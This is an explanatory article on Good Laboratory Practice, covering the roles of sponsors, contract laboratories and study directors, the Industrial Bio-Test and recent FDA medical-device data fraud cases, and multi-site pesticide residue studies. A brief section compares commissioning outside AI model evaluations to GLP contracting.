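# Sponsors, contract laboratories and multi-site studies under Good Laboratory Practice, and the commissioning of outside AI evaluations

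## Who does what in a study under Good Laboratory Practice

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for planning, running, recording, reporting and archiving the safety studies that companies submit to regulators in order to sell a drug, a pesticide or some other chemical product. It applies to non-clinical studies, which test substances on animals, plants, cell cultures, soil or water, or examine their physical properties. It does not apply to trials on human patients. The international text, the Principles of GLP, comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries. It is an annex to the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). The Principles cover pharmaceuticals, pesticides, cosmetics, veterinary drugs, food and feed additives and industrial chemicals, whether the studies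 take place in laboratories, greenhouses or open fields.

Regulators wanted such rules because they mostly judge studies that other people have run. The company that hopes to sell the product pays for the work and often hires a contract research organization (CRO), a company that runs studies for a fee, to do it. In the 1970s, US investigators found that one CRO, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, had fabricated data in studies that regulators had relied on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued GLP rules in December 1978. An international group of experts wrote the OECD's version in 1979 and 1980, and the OECD revised it in 1997. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 1999/11/EC* (1999) carried the revised text into EU law. The United States has kept its own rules, and the FDA's also cover medical devices and electronic products, according to the eCFR, the online edition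 of US federal regulations.

GLP governs how people conduct and record a study, but not which test they run. The OECD publishes test methods separately, in a collection of more than 160 Test Guidelines, and each national authority decides which studies a company has to submit. The OECD has described GLP as a "managerial concept", which is about right. A laboratory can comply with every clause and still run an insensitive test, and a fully compliant study can show that the product is poisonous. Compliance produces a record from which someone who was not there can work out what happened.

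### From the commission to the archive

The sponsor is the entity that commissions, supports or submits the study. It is usually the manufacturer, but it can also be a university or a government agency. The experts who revised the Principles in the 1990s could not agree on whether to include a section about sponsors, so the text gives sponsors only a few explicit duties. *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (OECD, 1998) sets out the rest as advice. A sponsor should make sure the laboratory can work under GLP, tell the laboratory that the study must follow GLP, and warn the staff of any known hazard.

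The sponsor often also supplies the test item, the substance or product under study. The sponsor and laboratory then need an agreed procedure for verifying that the item delivered is the one the sponsor meant to send. Someone also has to establish its batch number, purity, composition and stability. If the sponsor does not share those data with a contract laboratory, this has to be disclosed in the final report.

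The test facility is the organization that has charge of the whole study. It can be a CRO or the sponsor's own laboratory. Any other location that carries out a phase of the work, a chemical analysis for instance, is a test site. (The 1997 definition is muddier than this, since it stretches "test facility" over all the sites of a multi-site study together. The OECD's later guidance mostly reserves the term for the place where the study director works.)

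Management at the test facility must provide enough trained people and suitable equipment, and keep a master schedule of all the studies in progress. It must also approve the standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for routine tasks such as calibrating a balance. Management appoints the study director, the one individual responsible for the overall conduct of the study and its final report. The FDA takes the same position in its *Questions and Answers* on the US rules. *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (OECD, 1999) advises managers to consult the master schedule before choosing a study director, to see how much work the candidate already has.

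A study plan must be written before any work starts. It gives the aim of the study, the test item, the names and addresses of the sponsor and of every site, the people responsible, the test method, the doses, the schedule of measurements, the statistical methods and the records to keep. Quality assurance staff, who inspect the study but take no part in it, check that the plan contains everything GLP requires. The study officially begins on the day the study director signs the plan. Some countries' laws also require the sponsor to sign, because of legal questions about who is responsible for the data.

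People may depart from the plan afterwards, but they must document it. GLP calls an intended change an amendment and an unintended one a deviation. If the study director decides to add a blood sample in week six, that is an amendment, and the director must write it up with a reason, sign it, and send it to everyone who holds the plan before the sampling happens. If a technician forgets a blood sample that was in the plan, that is a deviation. Somebody must record it, and the study director must judge whether it harmed the study, approve any corrective action and report it at the end.

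Whoever records raw data, the original observations, must do so promptly and sign or initial and date each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the old one legible and add the reason, the date and their name. Computer systems need an audit trail that preserves the same information.

Quality assurance (QA) staff inspect the study, the facility, or processes that recur across studies, and report in writing to management and to the study director. At the end they compare the final report with the raw data and add a signed statement to the report listing what they inspected and when. They answer to the facility's own management, so they are independent of the study but not of the business. Government inspectors may occasionally need to read QA's reports to verify that QA is working, but the OECD, in its answers to frequently asked questions about GLP, warns them not to treat the reports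 as "an easy way to identify inadequacies" in the laboratory. This is presumably because QA staff would write down fewer criticisms if they expected every one to end up in an inspector's file.

The final report describes the methods, results, deviations and conclusions. The study director should sign it only when satisfied that it is complete, true and accurate, and the study officially ends on that date. By signing, the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data and declares how far the study complied with GLP, including any part that did not. Any later correction requires a signed amendment to the report. Under OECD guidance posted in August 2026, the amendment should contain the original passage, the new passage and a signed QA statement. If the study director has since left, a newly appointed director signs.

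Then the study director sends the plan, the raw data, the specimens, samples of the test item and the report to the archive, where management becomes responsible for them. National rules determine how long they stay there. If the facility goes out of business and has no legal successor, the archive passes to the sponsor.

### One person answers for the whole study

The study director is, in the OECD's phrase, the "single point of study control". A study has exactly one director at any given time because experience had shown that, when no one person is responsible, staff may receive conflicting instructions and carry out the plan badly. The director can delegate tasks, and in a multi-site study a principal investigator at a test site acts for the director in a delegated phase, but the director still approves the plan, its amendments and the final report. When a director leaves midway, management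 must document the replacement. The successor must find out, with QA's help, whether the study has complied with GLP so far, since the successor's signature will also cover the earlier work. The OECD leaves the legal meaning of the signature to national law.

The study director works at the test facility because a signature of this kind means little unless the signer can observe and direct the work. Someone at the sponsor's head office would have to rely on the laboratory's account, and their employer's product would depend on the outcome. The OECD accordingly gives the study director ultimate responsibility for the scientific validity of the study, while the sponsor decides, once the results are in, whether to apply to register the product. The OECD (2020) also strongly recommends that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people.

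The study director and the sponsor's representative are different people, but they may work for the same company. Large manufacturers often have their own GLP laboratories and employ both. A study director at a CRO works for a different company, but the sponsor is that company's customer. GLP allows both arrangements and, in each case, relies largely on written records as a safeguard. The laboratory keeps its correspondence with the sponsor so that an inspector can later see who asked for what.

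### Inspection, review and mutual acceptance

The inspectors come from a compliance monitoring authority, the national body that checks whether test facilities follow GLP. A 1989 OECD Council decision, reprinted in the OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995), requires member countries where such testing takes place to designate one. On a visit, inspectors examine how management has organized the facility, interview key staff and audit one or more studies by comparing the raw data with the report and checking the work against the study plan. Inspectors must have no financial or other interest in the facility, the studies or the sponsors, and a confidentiality clause between sponsor and laboratory does not prevent them from seeing data.

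After an inspection, the facility must correct any minor faults. If the faults are serious, the authority can publish its findings, recommend that a regulator reject a study, remove the facility from the national programme or, where the law allows, go to court. Most authorities run full inspections every two to three years, according to the OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019). At that pace, a busy laboratory will complete many studies that no inspector audits, so a study director's claim of compliance does not mean that the authority has verified it.

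The receiving authority is the regulator to which the sponsor submits the study. Its assessors judge the science and check the study's GLP status. They first look up the facility and every test site in annual lists that the monitoring authorities share on a restricted website. The names and addresses should match those in the report. There should be an inspection from a relevant time, which for most monitoring authorities includes one up to three years after the study ended. The inspection should also have covered the right kind of testing, since passing for water chemistry does not qualify a laboratory for toxicity testing. The assessors then check the report for the study director's signature and compliance statement, the QA statement and the deviations. A claim that a study ran "in the spirit of GLP" is a reason for doubt. If something looks wrong, the receiving authority can request an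 audit of that study, even when the facility has passed its inspections.

These checks allow a study done in one country to count in another, an arrangement known as mutual acceptance of data. The 1981 decision is binding and applies when the laboratory has followed both the OECD Test Guidelines and GLP, the national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory, and that programme has passed an OECD evaluation. If a laboratory in India tests an industrial chemical on these terms, the French authority has to accept the study for its assessment and cannot demand a repeat just because the work was done abroad. The authority can still interpret the results differently and reach its own decision about the chemical.

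All OECD members take part, and the OECD lists seven other countries as full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year and reduces animal testing.

In a multi-site study, the conditions apply to every site, so running one phase at a laboratory outside the participating countries can be enough to free other regulators from the duty to accept the data. Even if, say, a German authority inspects that laboratory, regulators in other countries may still reject the study.

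### Outside testing of AI models

AI developers have also begun to use outside testers. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, pays or invites third-party evaluators to test a model or review its safety claims, often shortly before release. The evaluators may be private firms, nonprofit research groups or government institutes. They check, for example, whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or whether it deceives its users. Many work remotely, using access to the model that the developer sets up, while an embedded evaluator has staff inside the company with access to its internal systems. Results often appear in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, and sometimes in a separate report by the evaluator. The developer resembles a GLP sponsor, the evaluator a contract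 laboratory and the model a test item, but no body of rules yet fixes the parties' duties in the way that GLP does. Developer and evaluator largely settle between themselves who plans the tests, how much access the evaluator gets, what the developer may change before publication and who signs the conclusions.

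## Hiring a contract laboratory and checking its work

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

In the early 1970s, a manufacturer that did not want to run a safety study in house could hire Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Northbrook, Illinois, then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of corporations, between 35% and 40% of all tests done in the country's private laboratories. These included chronic studies, in which rats eat a chemical for two years, most of their natural lives, and pathologists then examine the bodies for tumours and other damage. The client submitted IBT's report with its application to the FDA or to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers pesticides.

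Officials saw the report but not the animals. *Faking It*, by the journalist Keith Schneider, describes a room that people at IBT called the Swamp, where the company had installed an automatic watering system in 1970. Faulty nozzles sprayed the cages with cold mist, and water stood four inches deep on the floor. Mice drowned, and rats died of exposure. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that loose rats chewed the feet off caged ones, and that wild rats and escaped laboratory rats had become hard to tell apart. Some dead animals lay in their cages until they had no tissue left worth examining. Staff replaced other dead animals with live ones and did not record the swap.

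Smith worked on long-term studies of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals then common in paints, plastics and electrical equipment. He testified that nobody had weighed the rats during some periods. He plotted the weights he could find, and his superior, Paul Wright, then gave him invented figures to fill the gaps in the reports.

In 1976 the FDA found that IBT's raw data did not match its reports. Monsanto, the chemical company that had been IBT's largest customer, wrote in its backgrounder *Testing fraud* (2005) that the FDA discovered this during a routine inspection, and that the EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported a pesticide registration. The number of studies that failed is less certain. Truthout's *Failure to Regulate*, an article fiercely critical of the EPA, says that 99% of the long-term studies were invalid, across about 483 pesticide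 registrations. The article is partisan and its figure excludes shorter studies, so the figure is a poor guide to IBT's work as a whole. Monsanto conceded that the audit had found "some" toxicology studies of its weedkiller Roundup invalid, and wrote that it had repeated all the studies under the EPA's testing guidelines. Replacing a two-year rat study takes at least two years, and until then the regulator may have no valid evidence on the question the study was meant to answer.

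In May 1981 a federal grand jury indicted four men over a study of trichlorocarbanilide, an antibacterial used in soaps. According to the indictment, the report gave the study's length as 24 months, although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and understated how many had died. A court in Chicago convicted three of the men, including Wright, in 1983.

Some of the sponsors were presumably victims, but Monsanto is harder to see as one. Wright had worked there before he moved to IBT in 1970, and he returned in late 1972 as toxicology manager. In 1975 IBT's Joseph Calandra, later one of the four men indicted, sent Monsanto a draft report that described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked him to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and he did. When FDA and EPA investigators reviewed more of IBT's long-term studies in 1978, they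 found evidence that Monsanto had known of significant problems in two of them before it submitted the reports. A duty to check the laboratory would have helped sponsors that wanted to know what went on there, but it would have done little about a sponsor that wanted a favourable result even if it was wrong.

### What US law asks of the sponsor

The FDA's GLP rules of 1978 put most of the burden on the laboratory. Section 58.10, the provision on contractors, requires the sponsor of a GLP study only to tell any consulting laboratory, contractor or grantee it hires that the analysis or other service is part of such a study and must comply with the rules.

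A drug company may keep the rats in its own laboratory and send their blood to a clinical chemistry firm. That firm may work mostly on hospital samples and keep records differently. It cannot tell from a tube of blood that an inspector may later want to see the instrument's printout, so the sponsor has to tell it. But section 58.10 doesn't require the sponsor to visit the firm, audit it or look at its numbers.

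The definitions determine who has this duty. Anyone who submits a study to the FDA in support of an application counts as a sponsor, and the OECD's text likewise includes those who submit studies. A company can therefore become the sponsor of work it never commissioned by buying the finished report and submitting it. A testing facility is whoever uses the test article (the American term for the test item) in a test system, such as an animal or a cell culture. A laboratory that both initiates and conducts a study is its own sponsor.

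Inside the laboratory, section 58.33 makes the study director the single point of study control, as the OECD does. This is convenient for a sponsor that has hired a contractor, because it can ask one person about everything.

The EPA has separate GLP rules for pesticide studies, which require anyone who submits a study to attach a statement signed by the applicant, the sponsor and the study director (40 CFR 160.12). The signers can state that the study followed the rules or describe in detail every way in which it did not. A company that relies on somebody else's study may instead state that it neither sponsored nor conducted the work and does not know whether the work complied. A false statement can lead to prosecution or the loss of the applicant's registration. A manager who has to sign for a study has a reason to ask questions first, but the signatures do not prove that anyone checked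 the laboratory.

### The OECD's advice, duty by duty

The experts revising the OECD's GLP Principles disagreed about whether to include a section on sponsors and what it should contain, according to the foreword to the OECD's 1998 advice on sponsors (No. 11 in its GLP series). The foreword does not explain why, but enforcement was probably one obstacle. GLP relies on national inspectors who visit laboratories, and a sponsor's head office is not a laboratory and may be in another country, so binding duties on sponsors would have been hard to enforce. In January 1997, a small task group met in Lisbon for two days and drafted a text that the OECD published as advice instead, the first "Advisory Document" in the series.

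The sponsor usually initiates the study and submits the results to the regulator, so the OECD advises that it should take an active part in confirming that the work followed GLP. Sponsors "cannot rely solely on the assurances of test facilities" that they have hired, the OECD warns.

To do this, a sponsor first has to know the rules, and in particular who is responsible for what inside the laboratory. Sponsors can easily get this wrong when they split up the work. A company might pay one laboratory to dose the animals and sign its own contract with a pathology firm to read the tissue slides. The study director at the first laboratory still has responsibility for the whole study, including the raw data from a firm that he or she did not choose. (The OECD later wrote separate guidance, No. 13, on studies spread over several sites.)

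The sponsor then has to check the laboratory. The OECD suggests monitoring it before and during the study, to a degree that suits the nature, length and complexity of the work. A visitor would look at the building, equipment, written procedures and staff. The sponsor can also ask the national monitoring authority about the laboratory's current GLP status. Anyone who walked into the Swamp would have seen that IBT could not run a feeding study there, but an invented body weight looks like a real one. To catch it, a visitor has to ask for the original record from the balance, or notice that there isn't one.

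The 1997 Principles introduced the agreed procedure for verifying the test item's identity, in order to prevent mix-ups. A mix-up can ruin an otherwise perfect study because the data would describe the wrong substance. Either the sponsor or the laboratory may characterize the item chemically. If the sponsor does it, this should be stated in the final report, and the OECD warns that regulators in some countries may reject the study if the work was not done under GLP. When the sponsor warns the laboratory of a known hazard, it should also specify what protection the staff will need.

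When the studies are finished, the sponsor often assembles several into one package for the regulator. The sponsor is responsible for the integrity of that package, which must consist of "unaltered final reports". A sponsor that disagrees with a conclusion can say so in its own part of the application, but it may not edit the laboratory's text. This duty would not have prevented the change to the PCB report in 1975, because Monsanto asked for it while the report was still a draft. The OECD addressed that kind of pressure much later, in No. 21 of the series.

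The OECD also wants working lines of communication between the sponsor's representatives and the study director, quality assurance staff and laboratory management. A sponsor that inherits a closed laboratory's archive should arrange proper storage, so that someone can still find a particular specimen years later.

Telling sponsors to check the work is in some tension with leaving the study director responsible for its scientific validity. The two are compatible if the sponsor is responsible for its choice of laboratory and for what it submits, while the director is responsible for the work done in between. The text is only advice, so a sponsor that ignores it breaks no rule of GLP, but a regulator may not accept its study.

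### The FDA's proposal of 2016

The FDA tried to bring more of this into US law. In December 2010 it asked for comments on changing its GLP rules in nine areas, including sponsors' responsibilities and multi-site studies. It received about 90 comments and reviewed them with officials from the EPA, the Department of Agriculture and the National Institutes of Health. In August 2016 it published a proposed rule, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*.

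The main idea of the FDA's proposal was a "GLP Quality System", meaning the structure, responsibilities, procedures and resources that an organization uses to manage quality. The existing rules already require written procedures for tasks such as handling the test article, but they don't require a procedure for writing and maintaining those procedures, or one for periodically assessing whether the whole arrangement works. The FDA wanted to require both and to give management ultimate responsibility for the system. IBT's trouble was hardly a single bad procedure, and a rule aimed at management at least applies to the people who could have closed the Swamp.

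The FDA said that competing priorities and limited resources restrict the number of inspections it can make, so it looks to sponsors and laboratory managers to help ensure that the data are reliable. Reliability matters most in the studies done just before a new medical product is first tested in people, because the volunteers' safety depends on those studies.

The proposal also addressed the definition of a testing facility as whoever uses the test article in a test system. That definition fits a laboratory that doses rats, but it is awkward when a second company analyses the blood and a third reads the slides. Such studies had become common, often with layers of contracts and subcontracts. The FDA proposed a definition that would work for one site or many, with corresponding roles and a single final report for the whole study. Commenters had widely supported a clear division of responsibilities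 and better communication among the parties. The FDA could already disqualify a testing facility, and the proposal would have let it disqualify any person who conducts a phase of a study. The agency tried to keep all these changes close to the OECD's documents.

Using a 7% discount rate, the FDA estimated that the rule would cost $51.9 million a year over ten years, within a range of $34.4 million to $69.3 million. At 3%, the central estimate is $51.5 million. The costs would come from extra reporting and record-keeping, and initially from reading the rule, writing procedures and training staff. The agency expected better data but could not put a value on the improvement. It also acknowledged that the rule might hurt small firms. For makers of dental equipment with fewer than ten workers, the cost could be 1.87% to 8.94% of average annual sales, although the agency did not know how many of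 those firms ran GLP studies.

Industry had been asking for new rules since 2006, mainly lighter ones. Companies objected to provisions that assumed paper copies, and they wanted quality assurance units to stop having to keep the master schedule and copies of every protocol (the American term for a study plan). The FDA agreed that the rules should allow for current technology. Its proposal would reduce paper files, but it would also require a new quality system and cost companies about $50 million a year.

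Nearly ten years later, the FDA still applies the old rules. In a June 2026 letter to a Chinese laboratory, it relied on the existing sections on study directors and quality assurance units (FDA, 2026).

### Copied data from device laboratories

That letter belongs to a series of medical device cases about how well sponsors check the laboratories they hire. A device that touches the body usually needs biocompatibility tests, which look for harm from its materials. In a cytotoxicity test, technicians soak the device in a liquid and put the resulting extract on living cells. In a guinea pig maximization test, they expose guinea pigs to a similar extract and watch for allergic skin reactions. In an implantation test, they place pieces of the material in rabbit muscle, and a pathologist examines the tissue some weeks later. Many device makers pay contract laboratories to run these tests.

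On 20 February 2024 the FDA published a letter to industry, *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), reporting that a growing number of laboratories, many of them in China and India, were generating data that were fabricated, copied from other companies' submissions or otherwise unreliable. Within weeks FDA inspectors visited two laboratories in China, and they visited a third in January 2025.

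| Laboratory | FDA inspection | Warning letter | FDA rejects all study data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link, Tianjin | 26 February to 6 March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | 26 February 2025 |
| SDWH, Suzhou | 6 to 15 March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | May 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei, Suzhou | 6 to 14 January 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 12 June 2026 |

FDA's warning letter *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024) describes studies in which inspectors found that several animals had each gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. The company's president and one of its study directors told the inspectors that this was not possible. The study director explained that when technicians could not get a stable reading, they took the previous day's weight and added something to it. These invented weights went into the final report. An internal investigation at Mid-Link had already concluded that the study supervisor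 "did not pay attention to the data during the process".

Other faults at Mid-Link were closer to sloppiness. In one skin study, the bandages meant to hold the test material against the guinea pigs had fallen off into the bedding. In another, the animals in every cage were numbered 1 to 5 and nobody had written down the cage, so nobody could tell from the records which animals had received the test material. Quality assurance staff had audited reports without noticing discrepancies, and some studies were missing from the master schedule.

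The FDA (2025) based its later decision to reject Mid-Link's data on its own comparison of test reports. It found cytotoxicity studies from different dates with identical or nearly identical results, and different groups of guinea pigs with the same sets of starting weights. It also doubted a pig study of a device that reinforces surgical staples, because the bleeding assessments and weight gains were implausible. The agency asked Mid-Link to explain the data and why its own checks had missed the problem, and to give any reason to trust the laboratory's other work. Mid-Link promised a thorough investigation with outside experts but answered none of the questions. The FDA then rejected all data from Mid-Link's studies and declined to meet until the company had finished investigating.

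At SDWH, the trading name of an institute at Soochow University, technicians measured six samples per group for some cytotoxicity tests and used five. Leaving out one reading might be harmless, but a laboratory that does it without recording a reason can make a result look better by choosing which one to drop. Quality assurance staff should have caught this by comparing the report with the raw data. According to FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), they instead compared it with a handwritten or typed transcription that contained only the five chosen values. The sixth was in the electronic record, which the laboratory had not archived.

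The same staff were supposed to report problems while a study was running. In the FDA's examples, they delivered their findings on the day the final report was signed, in one case six weeks after the inspection. By then the study director could no longer fix anything in the experiment itself.

SDWH had discovered duplicated data in several of its own reports. It retrained the people who edited the reports, but not the study directors or quality assurance staff who had signed them. By 13 March 2024 it had not amended the reports, and the FDA could not establish whether SDWH had told the companies that paid for the tests. A sponsor may therefore be holding a report that the laboratory knows is wrong, and checking the laboratory before the study would not have revealed this.

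In another SDWH study, the sponsor itself asked for the final report to name a different polymer as the test material from the one named in the study plan, sample form and raw data. The FDA observed that the two polymers differ in texture, colour and opacity, so nobody could have mistaken one for the other. Neither the study director nor quality assurance recorded a deviation. The agency gives no reason for the sponsor's request, which may have been an attempt to correct the paperwork. But the result was a report on one material based on records of another, which the OECD's advice about verifying the test item is meant to prevent.

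In May 2025 the agency rejected all of SDWH's data too. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that "highly improbable" guinea pig data were again central to the case.

The worst findings came from CCIC Huatongwei. Nine guinea pig studies under four different study directors contained the same six pages of raw data, photocopied from one study to the next, including the technicians' signatures. The copied pages covered animal preparation, dosing, observations and results. In seven rabbit implantation studies, inspectors found weekly observation sheets that looked like photocopies with only the week number and date changed. The study directors wrote their reports from templates that already contained the observations, results and overall conclusions, according to FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025).

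The laboratory had known since 27 December 2024 that inspectors were coming. Its archivist and its quality assurance manager told the inspectors that staff had not archived any study plans or sample forms before that date, and had added them ahead of the visit. All the study folders on the archivist's portable drive showed changes dated about 5 January, the day before the inspection began. Even so, the archive room held only 7 of the first 21 study records the inspectors asked for, and 14 of 26 studies were missing from the master schedule.

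The laboratory then spent months trying to explain its data. Several implantation studies had identical tissue findings. The laboratory replied that the pathologist was mainly responsible for those, that the pathologist had since resigned, and that study directors at contract laboratories commonly report a pathologist's results without rereading the slides. The FDA did not accept this last point as an excuse, even though study directors are rarely pathologists. The study director had signed the pathology records and had overall responsibility under section 58.33, and the pathologist's resignation did not relieve the laboratory of its duty to find out what had happened.

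The laboratory also had to explain why guinea pigs in different studies had identical weights before and after treatment. It suggested that animals raised in similar conditions might grow alike, or that poor care might be to blame. The FDA answered that living animals vary even in a tightly controlled room, and that poor care would make their weights vary more. In the seven implantation studies, 84 rabbits with 560 implantation sites had gone through surgery with no recorded bleeding, discharge or tissue reaction. The laboratory said its technicians wrote "normal" when they judged a symptom unrelated to the test material. The FDA objected that nobody can decide what caused a symptom without first recording it.

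CCIC Huatongwei's defence included three documents produced by SDWH, at least two of which were test reports on the health and living conditions of its animals. The FDA was already rejecting everything from SDWH and did not consider these documents reliable. It also gave little weight to an offer to bring in outside auditors every quarter. It wrote that such audits can help, but that a laboratory also needs study directors, quality assurance staff and managers who find problems as they arise. In June 2026 the FDA began rejecting all of CCIC Huatongwei's data, and it will continue to do so until the laboratory has dealt with the problems.

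### Which submissions suffered, and what sponsors could have noticed

The agency did not name the devices involved. Its decisions cover every study from the three laboratories, so a company would lose its study even if the study was honest. When the FDA sent the first two warning letters, it announced that it did not intend to authorize a device if the decision depended on data from the laboratories that received them, and that it was evaluating the wider impact. After the decision on Mid-Link, the law firm Alston & Bird told device makers in *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) that it affected all applicants who relied on the laboratory's data. Mid-Link planned to keep working for existing customers under contracts already signed, and the FDA warned that it would have the same concerns about those studies.

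Most devices reach the US market when the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to one already sold there. Without usable data, the FDA cannot make that finding, so the sponsor gets no authorization, patients may wait longer for the device, and supplies may run short.

In its letter of February 2024, the FDA told device makers that they were responsible for qualifying the laboratories they hired and for the truth of everything they submitted. It said they should independently verify all results from outside testing. It encouraged them to use laboratories accredited under its voluntary Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, but added that accreditation did not replace the sponsor's assessment of the data. The letter goes much further than section 58.10, which only requires a sponsor to tell its contractor that GLP applies.

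It is less clear how much a sponsor could have caught. The FDA acknowledged that a company may not be able to tell that its results are copied from an unrelated submission. A client normally sees only its own report, while the agency can compare reports from many clients of the same laboratory. The FDA still expected companies to notice results that were "improbable or impossible on their face", and some were. A sponsor could have wondered why several animals had each gained exactly half a gram, or why a dozen rabbits had come through surgery without a blemish. A visitor who asked for the raw data at CCIC Huatongwei might have spotted identical pen strokes in week after week of the same study, but pages copied between different clients' studies would have looked fine to each client.

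A sponsor also has some reason not to check a laboratory's work closely. It wants a clean report, and a laboratory whose animals never fall ill can seem like a good one. If regulators reject all of a laboratory's data, sponsors have more reason to check, because they lose their studies even if they knew nothing about the problems.

The FDA has since repeated its instructions in *Notifications on Data Integrity*, which lists the three laboratories and tells sponsors to vet outside firms that do safety, performance and cybersecurity testing. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates this notice to 25 June 2026 and adds that the agency has given similar warnings to sponsors of drugs and biological products.

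## One pesticide residue study carried out at ten sites

A sponsor that hires one laboratory can send someone to see the whole study, but a pesticide residue study takes place at several sites. Field crews in different regions spray a crop, and a laboratory measures how much of the chemical is left on the harvest. GLP makes one study director responsible for all the sites, even though that person can't be in a Greek tomato field and a Spanish one on the same morning.

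### Where the principal investigator came from

The OECD wrote its 1981 Principles mainly for single-site studies, according to *The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice* (Cooper-Hannan, Harbell and colleagues, 1999), a workshop report on cell-culture tests. Government inspectors had also gained most of their experience in toxicology laboratories, where the early problems had come to light. In a field study, by contrast, nobody controls the weather, and a neighbour's sprayer can contaminate the crop.

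Experts from nine countries discussed the subject at a workshop in Vail, Colorado, in May 1991, chaired by David Dull of the EPA. They agreed that where the study director could not supervise the work directly, a staff member at the site could control it on the director's behalf. The OECD published their guidance in 1992 and called this person the principal investigator. OECD's *The Application of the GLP Principles to Field Studies* (1999) is the revised version. The 1997 Principles (OECD, 1998) extended the role to all multi-site studies, including, for example, a rat study whose blood samples go to another laboratory.

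Experts at a further workshop, in Horley, England, in June 2001, drafted guidance on how to run such studies. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice* (2001) records that fourteen countries sent comments, and the OECD (2002) published the result as No. 13 in its GLP series. That version is still current, since *OECD Documents on Good Laboratory Practice*, a list maintained by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), includes no later one.

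### A fungicide on tomatoes

The following fictional study shows how No. 13 works. A manufacturer, the sponsor, wants to sell a fungicide for outdoor tomatoes. Regulators must set a maximum residue limit, the most fungicide that tomatoes on sale may contain. To set it, they need to know how much remains on the fruit when a grower sprays as heavily and as late as the label allows.

The sponsor hires a contract research organization in Germany as the test facility, and the study director works there. Two of the eight field sites are in Spain and two in Italy, while Portugal, France, Greece and Morocco have one each. A laboratory in Belgium analyses the tomatoes. (The training slides by Rajashekhar, in *Good Laboratory Practices (GLP) Multi-site & Field Studies*, put the study director of a residue study at the analytical laboratory, which would leave nine sites instead of ten.)

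Each field site has a treated plot and a nearby unsprayed control plot, each at least 10 square metres. Seven days after the last spraying, the crew picks tomatoes from both plots and freezes them. It ships one bag from each plot to Belgium and keeps a second from each in its own freezer as a reserve. OECD's *Crop Field Trial* (2021), the test guideline for such studies, allows a single growing season if the fields cover a wide range of growing areas, and so of weather. When a crop has at least eight trials, the guideline requires only one sample from the treated plot at each sampling time, although some countries want two.

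### Choosing the sites and the investigators

The sponsor should consult the test facility's management before deciding to use several sites, because extra sites make a study harder to design and run and put its integrity at greater risk. They should consider each site's expertise, GLP status, resources and commercial viability. If a field station goes bankrupt in July, the study loses that station's tomatoes for the season.

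The sponsor could commission eight separate studies instead of one, each with its own study director, plan and report. Cooper-Hannan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for checking whether a new test method works in different laboratories. Each laboratory tests coded chemicals in a study of its own, and an independent facility analyses all the results. Independence helps there because the aim is to find out whether the laboratories agree. In the tomato study, the eight crews have to do the same thing, and somebody has to be able to instruct all of them. The OECD therefore wants one study plan, one study director and one final report, and it wants staff at every site to know from the start that they are working on part of a single study.

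The test facility's management approves the choice of sites. Managers should check that they can communicate easily with each site, that it has the right equipment and expertise, and that someone can carry out quality assurance there. The study director must also find the sites acceptable, which may mean visiting them. A sponsor can ask for a particular laboratory or offer its own, in which case the sponsor's staff work under the study director's control.

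The managers of each test site then choose its principal investigator. The tomato study has nine, one for each field and one in Belgium. The investigators help to draft the study plan and brief their staff. They make sure that staff record all the data, including any unexpected crop reactions, and that samples do not spoil or get mixed up. At the end, each investigator signs a report on their own phase. If an investigator leaves midseason, the site's managers appoint a successor, the study director amends the plan, and the successor assesses whether the work so far has complied with GLP.

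The study director's own location doesn't need a principal investigator. If one of the fields were a short drive from the German office, it could also do without one, because the director could supervise the crew personally. The director would tell the test facility's management, which would arrange quality assurance for the field, and the plan would list the people working there.

A principal investigator takes over some of the study director's duties, but the director still approves the plan, its amendments and the final report. Suppose disease threatens the Portuguese plot and the investigator there wants to spray a week early. The investigator may draft the amendment, but the director has to approve and issue it. If hail drives the crew off the field halfway through spraying, that is a deviation. The investigator can take corrective action at once, and must record what happened and tell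 the director as soon as practicable.

### One plan and nine lines

The study plan states which phase each of the nine investigators controls and how each site's data will reach the study director. It should preferably also list the investigators' telephone numbers. The director should circulate a draft so that the investigators can contribute technical details and confirm that they can do the work. An investigator's signature on the plan is enough to document their agreement to follow it.

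Plans for field studies need to be more flexible about dates than plans for rat studies, which can specify the day of every dose. Nobody can predict the exact day on which tomatoes in Portugal will ripen, so the OECD recommends tying spraying and sampling to the crop's stage of growth and giving only approximate dates.

The plan is normally in the study director's language. If the Greek crew needs a translation, every version should identify the original language, and somebody has to check that the translation is accurate and complete, because a wrong unit could lead the crew to apply the wrong dose. The director can delegate this check to a language expert, and should document it.

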